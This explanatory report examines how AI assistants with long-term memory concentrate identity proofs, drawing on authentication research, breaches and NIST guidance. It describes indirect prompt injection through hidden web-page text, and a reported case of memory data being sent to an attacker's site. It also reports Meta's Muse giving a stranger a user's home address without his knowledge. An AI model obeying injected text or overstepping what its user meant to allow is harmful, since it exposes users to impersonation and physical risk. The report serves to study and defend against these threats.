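# AI assistants with long-term memory as a single point of identity compromise

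## How assistants remember and how people prove who they are

An AI assistant with long-term memory is a program built on a large language model that keeps information about its user between conversations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse all do this, and they can also draw on accounts the user connects, such as email. After some months, an assistant may hold the name of the user's first pet, a few hundred samples of their writing and live connections to their accounts. Banks, shops and email providers use several of these to verify customers' identities. Anyone who can read what the assistant holds, or control the assistant, might therefore be able to impersonate the user in several places at once.

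Whether that worry is justified depends on what the assistant stores and what a bank accepts as proof of identity. An invented user, Bridget Kemp, illustrates both. She works at the front desk of a dental practice in Ohio, and her assistant is a composite of products on sale in 2026. In January she opens it for the first time and asks for help with a speech for her mother's seventieth birthday. She mentions her mother's maiden name, the street in Toledo where the family used to live, and the dog they had when she was six.

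### Forms of memory

A language model on its own retains nothing from a conversation. It works from the text in its context window, and a new conversation starts with a new window. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger window improves recall within one session but does not carry its contents over to the next. To carry them over, the developer needs a separate store and software that writes to it, finds the right entry later and puts that entry back into the window, where it can affect what the model does. Lin and colleagues call these steps write, store, retrieve and execute. Assistants differ mostly in what they write down and when they fetch it.

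The simplest form of long-term memory is a list of saved facts. When a user asks her assistant to remember that she can't eat walnuts, the software adds a line to the list, which it can use in any later chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives names, favorite colors and dietary preferences as typical entries. ChatGPT can also save a detail without being asked. The user can open the list in the settings and delete a line. The list is separate from the chats, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the chat in which a fact came up does not necessarily delete the saved fact.

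Bridget never asked her assistant to note where she works, but by spring it has a short description of her that includes the dental practice, her mother's bad hip and her liking for brief emails. This is the second form of memory, a summary that the software rewrites as conversations accumulate. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", a background process that, according to the company as quoted by Reece (2026), draws on many conversations and needs no explicit request to remember something. An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organizations still have, rewrites its summary every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. ChatGPT users can read and correct their summary, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported in June 2026, but OpenAI calls it a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT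 can still use. Summaries can also be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one; the stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had.

The third form, search over past chats, goes back to the conversations themselves instead of using a summary. When Bridget asks in June for "that speech for Mom", the software searches her history, picks out the relevant passages and copies them into the new conversation. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Claude shows the search on screen as a step the model took, with links to the original chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT may list its sources under an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. OpenAI sets no separate storage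 limit on what the model can look up this way. This form probably matters more for identity than the first two, because the saved speech includes Bridget's mother's maiden name, which a good summary of Bridget would have no reason to mention.

All of these records sit on the company's servers, where people other than the user can look at them. OpenAI keeps content on its own systems and those of service providers, in the US and elsewhere, and gives a limited number of authorized staff access to it. When the assistant is used at work, the employer can also see some of the records. Anthropic does not let the owner of a company account view or edit an employee's individual memories, but it includes memory entries in standard exports of conversation history.

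Some agents, meaning assistants that carry out a task over many steps without waiting for a prompt each time, keep their own notes in ordinary files. Reece mentions Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenClaw, a personal agent, which both use many files in Markdown, a plain-text format. The files are usually stored on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent reads them at the start of a session or when a task requires them. Reece finds this "fairly transparent", and anyone who can open the folder can indeed read the memory, as can any other program with access to it. Lin and colleagues cite an experimental system, MemT-1.0, that instead stores what it learns by changing a matrix of numbers. To correct one fact in that system, an auditor must first work out which changes produced it.

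The last form is data that the assistant reaches through connected accounts. The original stays in Gmail or at the bank, and the assistant fetches what it needs during a task. In August Bridget connects her email to find a plumber's invoice. The assistant can now search eleven years of messages, including what her sister wrote about her divorce. In the Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent that reads an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says in the same article that when a user connects a credit card, the agent takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has already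 seen.

One fact can sit in several of these places, so removing it takes work. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Deleting a conversation in Claude does not delete the memory entries that came from it. Google asks Gemini users to both delete the chats and disconnect the app, because doing only one leaves an accessible copy. If Bridget wanted to remove her mother's maiden name, she would have to think of the speech, any note made from it, and every email from that side of the family.

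### What the products keep

ChatGPT's memory has the largest documented scale. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" over several years. The range of accounts and records those users can connect has grown quickly since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that in September subscribers in the US could link their Experian credit report and get alerts about new accounts and addresses. In October the company began extending bank connections to free users in the US and added iCloud mail and calendars for everyone. ChatGPT also has a tab for health records, and it saves the selfies that shoppers upload to try on clothes virtually so they can be used again.

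Dots are OpenAI's agents in ChatGPT. Each has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI launched them on September 29 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, says a dot will learn what matters to its user and gives the example of a dot that notices a jump in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. Grantham-Philips reports that users can turn off memory sharing between a dot and ChatGPT, but that this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

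Anthropic extended Claude's memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. The current version saves separate topics during the conversation, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. These topics cover the user's work, communication style, and the people and places in their life. Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud.

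Google instead started from data it already had. On January 14, Woodward (2026) announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that US users could link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini and choose which apps to include. By March, the list also included Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping, though only for paying adults in the US. To connect Photos, users had to turn on face grouping and mark which face was theirs. Gemini also uses past chats and instructions the user has written, and Google says it will try to show which connected source an answer came from.

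Meta's Muse has been an agent since its release in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. Meta gives each Muse its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud that also stores the user's data and login credentials. The agent can use a stored password without seeing it. Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that even Meta cannot get in. Meta has not offered that protection with the standard version. Grantham-Philips writes that downloads have risen sharply since the launch.

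The companies' memory rules are indirect evidence of what people confide in assistants. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity, but users who are tired of explaining them again can let Claude save them. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even on request, which suggests that some people do type these things. This ban applies only to memory entries, and chat search is a separate feature, so an account number that Bridget pastes into an ordinary chat presumably stays there until she deletes it. Anthropic does turn off both memory and later search for chats that used bank accounts linked through its finance feature. ChatGPT's memory, by contrast, can include sensitive information that the user shares, and OpenAI recommends a temporary chat without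 personalization for anyone who wants to avoid that.

### Identification, authentication and authorization

When Bridget phones her bank and gives her name and account number, she is identifying herself, or claiming to be a particular customer. Anyone could make that claim, so the bank checks it, perhaps by sending a code to her phone. This check is called authentication. If she then asks to raise her daily transfer limit, the bank has to decide whether this customer is allowed to do that. This decision is called authorization. For a sensitive request, the bank may first require a fresh, stronger check, known as step-up authentication.

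Proofs of identity come in three kinds, called factors: something a person knows, such as a password or PIN; something they have, such as a phone or bank card; and something they are, such as a fingerprint, face or voice. Two-factor authentication requires proofs of two different kinds, because a thief who gets one proof often gets others of the same kind. Someone who finds the notebook where Bridget keeps her password and PIN has both, but still doesn't have her phone. A passkey, a newer replacement for the password, is a login key stored on a device or in a password manager. The device or password manager uses the key to answer a mathematical challenge from the website, without revealing a secret that someone could copy.

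Knowledge-based authentication belongs to the first kind. The service asks for personal facts, such as a first pet's name or an old address, on the assumption that only the customer knows them. That assumption was unreliable even before assistants began collecting such facts.

After a successful login, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that marks the browser as signed in, so the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. The website treats whoever presents that token as the user. An assistant account can also prove who someone is to other companies' products. Since September 29, people have been able to sign in to participating products with their ChatGPT account. The product receives their name, email address and any profile picture, but not their conversations or memory.

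People forget passwords and lose phones, so nearly every service has an account recovery procedure. Recovery is a second way into the account, which is only as secure as the weaker of the two ways in. Often the service emails a reset link to the address on file. Bridget's pharmacy, airline and gas company all do this and have the same address for her, so a person who can read her inbox may be able to reset three passwords without knowing any of them. More careful services ask for further proof before allowing a reset, and others fall back on personal questions.

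Authorization gets harder to follow once an agent acts for the user. In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that within a day, without his knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message that Robb was there. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, and Robb had expected it to. But he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected Marketplace, where his pickup address was on file. He had authorized more than he realized, and the incident involved no break-in or failed login. He afterward disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

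Bridget arrives at much the same place by small steps. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes this process in a real product. A new dot has access only to its own cloud computer and asks for more when a task needs it, and the requests felt natural. Bridget's assistant asks for her calendar when she wants a dentist's conference moved, and for her bank account in October when she wonders where the money goes. In December she tells it to pay the gas, electricity and internet bills as they arrive in her inbox and to ask her about anything over $200. Each permission made sense for the task at hand, but she has never decided to give one program her family history, her correspondence and her money.

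### Indirect prompt injection

An assistant that reads web pages, emails and files takes in text from people other than its user. In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in that text so that an assistant will follow them as if the user had given them. Suppose Bridget asks for a shopping list based on a pancake recipe she found online. As a joke, the recipe's author has added a line in white letters on a white background that tells any AI reading the page to put a pineapple on the list. Bridget can't see the line, but her assistant reads it and adds a pineapple to the flour, eggs and milk.

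The trick can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one run of words, and it has no fully reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow. It is "indirect" because the joker never touches Bridget's chat or her account. The trick can work just as well by email, and anyone who knows her email address can send her a message. Robb's case was simpler. The buyer asked for the address in an ordinary message, and Muse, which had permission to answer, gave it.

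Memory lets text that an assistant reads now affect what it does later. If a recipe page leads Bridget's assistant to record that she likes pineapple on her shopping lists, the assistant will add it again next week, long after the page is closed. Lin and colleagues therefore look for problems first at the point when the assistant writes to memory, and ask whether the software checks where text came from before storing it as though the user had approved it.

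## What makes something a single point of identity compromise

A single point of identity compromise is one thing whose capture lets an outsider pass several identity checks that their designers meant to be independent. The outsider may need to control it or only read it. Suppose Bridget's bank asks for a password and then texts a code to her phone. If she keeps the password in a note on that phone and leaves the phone unlocked on a bus, whoever picks it up can pass both checks.

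### Outages, breaches and single takeovers

Engineers more often speak of a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown stops a whole service. In November 2025, a database at the password manager 1Password ran out of capacity. According to 1Password's *Service Degradation Affecting Sign In, SSO, MFA* (2025), customers in the US region had trouble signing in and opening their stored passwords for about an hour. The outage didn't let anyone else sign in as them, and the company reported no effect on customer data.

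An ordinary data breach exposes information without necessarily letting anyone pass an identity check. In June 2026 hackers broke into Klue, a supplier to the password manager LastPass, and used its access to take LastPass customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and support records. The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* reports that stored passwords were unaffected. Customer details also leaked from 1Password in November 2026, after someone compromised an employee's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, but the passwords should be safe, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *1Password admits major data breach*. Details like these can make an impostor more convincing, but they prove identity only if a company accepts them as proof.

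Taking over one account gives an attacker even narrower access. If a stranger guesses the password to Bridget's pizza delivery account, he can order pizza on her card. The compromise is limited to that account unless she used the same password elsewhere, or another company verifies her identity with something the stranger can see there.

### Mat Honan's chain of accounts

*How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012) describes how hackers who wanted Honan's three-character Twitter name took it over in August 2012 by going through his Amazon, Apple and Google accounts. Amazon's phone support let them into his account, where they could see the last four digits of his credit card. Apple's phone support accepted those digits and a billing address as proof that the caller was Honan, although the caller could not answer his security questions. The Apple account included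 the email address Honan had given Google for recovery, and his Google account let them reset the Twitter password. The hackers called Apple at 4:33 p.m. and were posting as Honan by 5:12. In between, they erased his phone, tablet and laptop to stop him getting back in, which also erased more than a year of photos of his baby daughter.

Honan calls the Apple ID a "single point of entry". The hackers didn't have to guess a password. Amazon showed the last four digits of his credit card number because it saw no danger in them, while Apple treated them as a secret. Neither company would have found the problem by examining only its own procedures. Apple said its staff had not fully followed its policies and that it was reviewing how it resets passwords. Honan thinks two-factor authentication on his Google account would have stopped the attack.

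The hackers had to gather their facts from several places. An assistant connected to Honan's email might have found the billing address, the card digits and the names of his other accounts in one search.

### Email accounts and phone numbers

Honan's case depended on careless phone support, but someone who controls an email account can often take over the owner's other accounts without anyone's help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, examined 239 of the busiest websites and found that access to the registered email address was enough to recover the password at 89.1% of them and to take over the account at 81.1%. At the other sites, the intruder might still lack the username, or the site might block an unusual login. They call the email account a single point of failure, though they describe impersonation rather than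 an outage.

More recent figures are similar. Wang, Arora and Reiter (2025), in *The 2FA Illusion*, tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024. They opened accounts where needed, logged in, and pretended to have forgotten the password. They then turned on two-factor authentication where the site offered it and repeated the process. The table shows their results for the 49 sites that allowed login with a single proof.

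| What the outsider can use | Sites it opens directly | Sites it opens once password resets count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | 16.3% | 89.8% |
| Codes by text or voice call | 16.3% | 63.3% |
| Passkeys | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| The user's phone, without email | 40.8% | 69.4% |
| The user's phone, with email | 44.9% | 98.0% |

A password reset can also cancel the benefit of a second check. Wang and colleagues write each site's rules as logic, with X for getting into the account, P for the password and S for a code sent by text. If a site requires both, its rule is X ⇐ P ∧ S, meaning that the password and code together are sufficient. Suppose the same site lets anyone who receives a text choose a new password, which is P ⇐ S. Replacing P with S in the login rule gives X ⇐ S ∧ S, which is the same as X ⇐ S. The login page still requires two proofs, but anyone who receives the texts can supply both.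 Wang and colleagues found weak links of this kind at major websites, which they do not name.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) expresses the same idea as a scoring rule. If a user must present several proofs together, the combination gets the score of the strongest, but if any one of them is enough, it gets the score of the weakest. An account with an excellent login and a poorly protected recovery email therefore gets the recovery email's low score.

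Criminals can take over a phone number through a SIM swap, in which they get the phone company to move the number to a SIM card they hold. The victim's login codes then arrive on the criminals' phone. The Justice Department has gone to court for more than $5 million in bitcoin that it says thieves took from five people this way between October 2022 and March 2023.

An assistant adds more risk through Bridget's email than through her phone. An outsider would normally have to get past her email provider's login to read her inbox. If the assistant can read the inbox, an outsider who controls the assistant may be able to read a reset link without that login, and also gets saved facts and bank records that may never have been in her email. An assistant running in the cloud doesn't ordinarily receive her texts. At most, it might supply personal details that help a caller pass as Bridget when asking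 the phone company to move her number.

### Password managers and the LastPass breach

A password manager is a single point of identity compromise almost by design, and its makers use encryption to keep outsiders from exploiting that. The user's device encrypts the collection of passwords, called a vault, with a key derived from one master password. The company stores the encrypted vault but not the master password, so in principle it can't read the contents.

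In the 2022 LastPass breach, one employee's master password was a single point of identity compromise inside the company, even before anyone touched customers' data. According to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), a hacker first compromised an employee's work laptop and took encrypted company credentials. LastPass believed the keys to them were safe in the vaults of four senior employees. The hacker then broke into the personal computer of one of the four and recorded the master password as the employee typed it. That password opened both the employee's personal vault and the business vault, where the keys were.

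The hacker stole backups of all LastPass customer vaults, in which the website addresses were readable but the passwords were encrypted. LastPass (2023) told customers that the hacker had also taken a backup of its authenticator app's seeds, the long-lived secrets used to generate login codes. That backup was encrypted too, but the hacker stole the decryption key. Customers who used LastPass for both passwords and login codes therefore had data for both factors stolen in one breach.

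Sources disagree on whether the thieves then opened customers' vaults. The ICO, which fined LastPass £1.2 million over a breach that affected up to 1.6 million UK users, found no evidence that the hacker had decrypted customers' passwords. But KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports on a court filing in which US federal agents concluded that the same attackers used a password from a stolen vault in a $150 million cryptocurrency theft. Researchers had already found that the victims of dozens of six-figure thefts had once kept the recovery phrase for their cryptocurrency in LastPass's notes. Many were long-standing customers with simple master passwords and older, weaker protection against guessing. LastPass says it has seen no conclusive evidence of a link. The agents' account seems more likely given the pattern of victims, and it is consistent with the ICO's finding, because thieves guess master passwords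 on their own computers, where neither LastPass nor the ICO would notice.

Paul (2026) writes in *The Memory Heist* that AI memory systems hold "more information than most password managers". That is probably true of information about someone's life, but a password manager is still more useful to a thief trying to get into accounts. Bridget's vault would give a thief the working password to her bank, along with any card numbers and documents she stored there, while knowing her old street in Toledo might help only with a company that asks about it. Meta's Muse narrows the difference because it stores login credentials as well as memories.

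An assistant adds text that software can read without the user's master password. The service has to decrypt its records before the model can use them, for example to plan a birthday speech. Password managers are also vulnerable, despite their encryption. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 attacks on Bitwarden, LastPass and Dashlane that someone in full control of the company's servers could carry out, most of which recovered passwords. The companies were working on fixes when the paper was published. Still, an intruder would need to both take over the servers and exploit a flaw in the encryption, which is much harder than reading a store of plain text.

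### The human secretary

People trusted one another with this much access long before they trusted software with it. A dentist's employee, for example, might order supplies on his credit card, answer email in his name, and know his date of birth and when he'll be away. A con artist who fooled that employee could do the dentist a lot of harm.

Bridget, the dentist's secretary, knows his voice and would think it odd if he phoned from Florida to ask for his own date of birth. When she calls his bank, she says she is calling for him. This is delegation, and the bank can refuse to discuss the account with her. She also wouldn't obey an instruction hidden in white text at the bottom of a supplier's invoice, but an AI assistant might. The assistant also works at any hour and can search eleven years of mail in seconds. Because it shares its software with millions of other assistants, a trick that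 works on one may work on many, whereas a con artist has to start again with each secretary.

### The four premises

The argument that assistants are a single point of identity compromise depends on four premises, all of which must be true of the same accounts.

Concentration is the premise that the assistant holds or can reach several proofs of identity, as Bridget's assistant and the personal agents described in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) do. It would be false for someone who uses an assistant only for recipes and connects nothing to it. It would also be false if the product separated personal facts, email access and payments so that no one could reach them all through the same assistant.

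Acceptance means that banks, shops and email providers still treat personal facts and emailed links as proof of identity. A dog's name, for example, helps an impostor only if a company uses it to verify callers. If companies stopped accepting such proof, an outsider who read everything in Bridget's assistant could not use it to pass as her, though she would still suffer a serious loss of privacy.

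Reach is the premise that an outsider can get the proofs of identity, either by reading the assistant's memory or by steering the assistant. Paul's demonstration, in which Claude sent his personal details to a website he controlled, is one reason to take the premise seriously. To rule it out, a company would have to stop outsiders both from reading the memory and from giving the assistant instructions.

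The last premise, dependence, is that the proofs fail together. An assistant that holds five proofs might still be fairly safe if an outsider had to defeat a separate protection for each. Dependence would be false if, for example, reading the memory gave no access to email and every payment needed Bridget's approval on a device the assistant couldn't operate.

### What a shared weakness does to the odds

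An example with invented numbers shows why dependence between checks matters. Suppose an outsider has a 0.02 chance in a given year of getting past the first of two checks at Bridget's bank and a 0.03 chance of getting past the second. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting past both is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, or 6 customers in 10,000.

A single event could also defeat both checks, such as an outsider gaining control of an assistant that can reach both proofs. If the chance of that is 0.01, the checks work as before in the other 99% of cases, and the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0006, or about 0.0106. That is about 106 customers in 10,000 instead of 6, nearly 18 times as many.

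If the bank made each of its checks ten times harder to beat, the total would fall only to about 0.0100. Making the shared event ten times rarer would lower it to about 0.0016. In this example, the bank would gain little by improving its own checks, because nearly all of the risk comes from an assistant it doesn't run.

### Accounts that also require a device

The main objection is that many accounts also require a device the assistant does not hold. Someone who read everything in Bridget's assistant would still need her phone to log in to those accounts.

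Two-factor authentication protects some accounts from being taken over through a password reset. Wang and colleagues tested 50 websites, 33 of which offered it. At 21 of those, once the user had turned it on, logging in required a text or voice code, an authenticator app or a passkey, which normally means having the user's phone. Resetting the password didn't remove this requirement.

At the other 12, a code sent by email could be the second proof. At 18 of the 33, email alone was enough to reset the password even with two-factor authentication on. Where a site allows both, a person who can read the inbox can complete the login without the phone. The objection also doesn't apply to the 17 sites that offered no second factor, or to the many accounts whose owners never turned it on, since only one of the 33 sites required it. The study is less informative about banks because it included only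 five financial sites, all ones where one of the researchers already had an account.

The researchers also left out stolen sessions, where someone uses a login the real user has already completed. The LastPass hacker got past the senior employee's second factor with a cookie that marked the device as trusted. An assistant with a standing connection to an account can pose a similar problem. Bridget's bank texted her a code when she linked her account in October, and her assistant has been able to read her transactions ever since without needing another code.

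## Security questions and an assistant that knows the answers

In her first conversation with her assistant, Bridget mentioned her mother's maiden name, a street where she used to live and a childhood dog. Banks and websites have asked about all three in security questions for decades. The added risk from an assistant knowing the answers depends on how much protection the questions gave before assistants existed, and on who still relies on them.

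### Static and dynamic questions

Knowledge-based authentication has two forms. In the static form, the customer picks questions when she opens an account and gives answers that she must repeat later. In the dynamic form, she sets up nothing because the company takes its questions from records that somebody else keeps, usually a credit bureau. It might ask which of four lenders gave her a car loan in 2019. Rabkin described both forms in *Personal knowledge questions for fallback authentication* (2008). By then, several American credit bureaus were asking multiple-choice questions about people's past finances, and the security company RSA sold a version that used public records. Dynamic questions work only as long as the company can search the records much better than an impostor can. Rabkin thought this advantage was hard to verify and likely to shrink.

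Security questions are weak because they rely on personal facts. A bank can require a long password, but it can't control the length of a childhood dog's name. Most dogs' names are common, which makes them easier to guess, and the customer's relatives may know the name too. If it leaks, the customer can't change it as they would a password.

Companies also struggle to store the answers safely. A well-run website keeps only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can compare with what the user types but can't turn back into the password. A hash matches only if the user types exactly the same thing. *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, part of the digital identity guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes for the US government, gives the example of someone who registers "Central High School" and later writes "Central HS". To allow for such differences,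 many companies store the answers in readable form. A thief who steals them from one company can then try them at others, because customers reuse their answers.

A bank can't solve this by asking more intimate questions. Rabkin pointed out that people won't tell a bank about their medical or sexual history, so the bank has to ask about things they wouldn't mind sharing but happen not to have published. These answers are protected by being hard to find. Rabkin expected that protection to weaken as people put more of their lives online and search tools improved.

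### How easily other people could answer

Rabkin studied what banks asked by having volunteers go through the "forgotten password" procedure on their own accounts at 20 financial websites between November 2007 and February 2008. Fifteen of the sites relied on questions of some kind, including requests for account numbers and PINs. He collected just over 200 questions about personal history and taste. Nearly a third had somebody's name as the answer, and six banks asked for the name of the customer's first pet.

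About 12% of the questions had answers that software could extract from a social network profile. Of the questions whose answers people could be expected to remember, slightly over 70% had answers that an impostor who knew the customer's identity had a good chance of finding. These figures rest on Rabkin's own classification of the questions, which he didn't test by trying to answer them for real customers.

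Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, had participants answer the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for resetting email passwords, and asked the participants' acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% of the answers correctly. That result comes from a small group, the acquaintances of 32 email users, according to Science 2.0. Dark Reading's *Study* reported that partners whom the participants did trust guessed 28% correctly on questions for Microsoft's Hotmail.

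Strangers could guess the answers to security questions nearly as well as untrusted acquaintances. Schechter and colleagues found that someone who tried the other participants' most popular answers would guess 13% of answers correctly within five attempts, partly because the participants lived in the same area. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

An attacker who doesn't care whose account he opens needs even less. A group including Joseph Bonneau, then at Cambridge, measured how common different names are to estimate how easily an attacker could guess the answers to questions about them. Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2010) quotes their finding that, for every kind of name except full names, at least 1 guess in 256 would be right. With three guesses per account, the attacker would get into about 1 account in 84. He would be unlikely to get into Bridget's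 account in particular, but with a list of 100,000 customers he would get into about 1,200 accounts.

The largest study, *Secrets, lies, and account recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015), used Google's records of hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million attempts to recover accounts. Two of the researchers summarized the results for the public in *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015). A single guess of "pizza" for an English speaker's favorite food would be right 19.7% of the time. Ten guesses at a Korean speaker's city of birth would succeed 39% of the time.

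Harder questions also locked out account owners. Only 9% of users could recall their frequent flyer number, and 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall their answers at all. More than 80% of the same users successfully entered a code that Google texted them. Memory for tastes was especially unreliable. PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break* reports that 74% of users could recall their answer about their favorite food after a month, but only 47% could after a year.

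Among users who admitted to giving false answers to security questions, 37% said they did it to make the answers harder to guess. This had the opposite effect, because they tended to choose the same false answers.

Asking two questions at once helps against guessing. Google never did this, but Bursztein and Caron calculated what would happen if it had.

| What the user must answer | Impostor succeeds within ten guesses | Real user remembers |
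| --- | --- | --- |
| City of birth | 6.9% | 79% |
| Father's middle name | 14.6% | 74% |
| Both | 1% | 59% |

The bottom row is close to the product of the two rows above it: 0.069 × 0.146 is about 0.01, and 0.79 × 0.74 is about 0.58. The gain in security therefore depends on the impostor having to guess each answer separately. An impostor who has found a record containing both answers doesn't have to guess either one.

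### From Sarah Palin to the Equifax breach

On September 16, 2008, while Sarah Palin was the Republican candidate for vice president, news broke that someone had got into her Yahoo email account. The intruder had answered her security questions, which, according to Bonneau and colleagues, asked first for her date of birth and then where she had met her husband. *What's in a Name?* (Bonneau, 2010) lists this among cases where the attacker found the answers by searching the web. Few people have biographies as public as Palin's, but an ordinary person's family history isn't well hidden either. Bonneau also cites research that found 30% of people's mothers' maiden names in marriage and birth records.

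Dynamic questions failed on a larger scale in 2015. Taxpayers could download records of their past returns from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website Get Transcript. Users had to enter a Social Security number, date of birth, filing status and address, then answer questions based on the taxpayer's credit file. Criminals who had collected people's details elsewhere answered the questions, downloaded the records and used some of them to claim false refunds. The IRS closed the site that May. By the following February, it thought the criminals might have taken the records of more than 700,000 taxpayers.

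In 2017 hackers broke into Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, and took the names, Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses of about 147 million people. Credit bureaus were the main source of dynamic questions, so the breach cast doubt on those questions even at companies that had kept their own systems secure.

In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told six agencies to strengthen their online identity checks and said they shouldn't base questions on credit bureau data. According to PYMNTS, a trade publication, only the IRS and the General Services Administration had dropped knowledge-based checks. PYMNTS also reported that the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service planned to use them less, and that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services had no plans to stop, because of the cost. Large government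 agencies were still accepting personal facts as proof of identity two years after the Equifax breach and four years after Get Transcript.

### What NIST forbids and permits

In its 2017 guidelines, NIST withdrew security questions as a way to log in, explaining that they often rely on information that is "private but not secret". It still allowed them in identity proofing, the check on who someone is when they first enroll. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), a service could use them to verify weaker kinds of identity evidence, but they couldn't meet the requirements of the two higher levels of assurance.

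The current edition, from July 2025, removes that role. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) prohibits services from using knowledge-based verification or authentication to verify identity at any level. A separate passage on fraud allows a service to use knowledge-based verification in its fraud management program, where it could presumably treat a wrong answer as a warning sign.

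NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits services from prompting users to rely on security questions (its example is the name of a first pet) when they choose a password. It also prohibits services from letting users store a password hint that someone who hasn't logged in can see.

NIST's rules on account recovery are slightly more permissive. They describe recovery with a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file or to a trusted contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. If the service never checked who the user was, she has to use one of the codes, so personal questions alone can't get her back in. A service may also offer its own method, such as a conversation with a member of staff, if it analyzes the risk and documents the method. The recovery rules don't mention security questions by name. A service that wanted to keep them might try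 to offer them as its own method, but it couldn't use them when repeating the identity check.

NIST doesn't let services use an emailed code as a second proof at login, but it does let them email recovery codes. The service must also notify the user of every recovery through all the email addresses and phone numbers it holds for notices. That would help Bridget if an impostor could read her email but didn't have her phone.

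All of these rules bind federal agencies but are voluntary for businesses such as banks, shops and phone companies. David Temoshok of NIST told PYMNTS that industry adopts many of the standards, but that personal questions and plain passwords were still common.

### Who still asks

Nobody seems to have published a count of the companies that use security questions in 2026. NextgenID (2026) writes that services with strong logins often fall back on an emailed link or security questions for account recovery. NextgenID sells identity checks, so it has a reason to describe competing methods as weak, but Wang and colleagues also found email resets at most large websites in 2024.

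Credit bureaus have a particular reason to keep dynamic questions because they own the records used to create them. AnnualCreditReport.com, where Americans order free copies of their credit reports, has long asked people about past loans and addresses before showing them their reports.

Personal questions will probably last longest on the telephone. A caller can't present a passkey by speaking, and the bank's employee already has facts about the customer on screen to ask about. Company help desks have a harder version of this problem, because an employee who phones for help logging in has often just lost the device that would have proved who she was. Asking for a date of birth and a manager's name takes twenty seconds and costs almost nothing. Mat Honan's hackers got into his Apple account through a phone call like this, without needing to answer his security questions.

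Companies that still ask security questions may require more than a right answer. Bonneau and colleagues stress that Google never relied on answers alone. It used questions only in some account recoveries and combined them with other evidence, such as whether the attempt looked suspicious. A bank may likewise tell a caller who answers correctly the account balance, but require a texted code before moving money. The assumption that companies accept a right answer as proof of identity is therefore weak for websites that follow NIST and stronger on the phone, where outsiders also have the hardest time seeing what companies accept.

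### What an assistant's memory adds

Suppose Bridget's credit union asks callers for a previous address, a first pet's name and the amount of a recent payment. An impostor without access to her assistant would have to look in several places, perhaps a stolen database for the address, an old Facebook post for the pet's name and her recycling for a bill showing the payment. He would also have to be sure that each fact belonged to the right Bridget Kemp. Rabkin noted that attackers with a stolen list of account numbers and a separate list of personal details can't simply match the two lists by name, because so many people share the same name. The facts in the assistant's memory are already linked to Bridget, since everything there concerns her or the people around her.

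Asking several security questions no longer helps if an attacker can get all the answers from one place. Google calculated that someone guessing both the city of birth and the father's middle name would succeed 1% of the time. Real users remember both answers 59% of the time, and someone who knew everything Bridget knows would do about as well as she would. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap between guessing and knowing, and it assumes the assistant has both answers, when it may have stored her birthplace but not her father's middle name.

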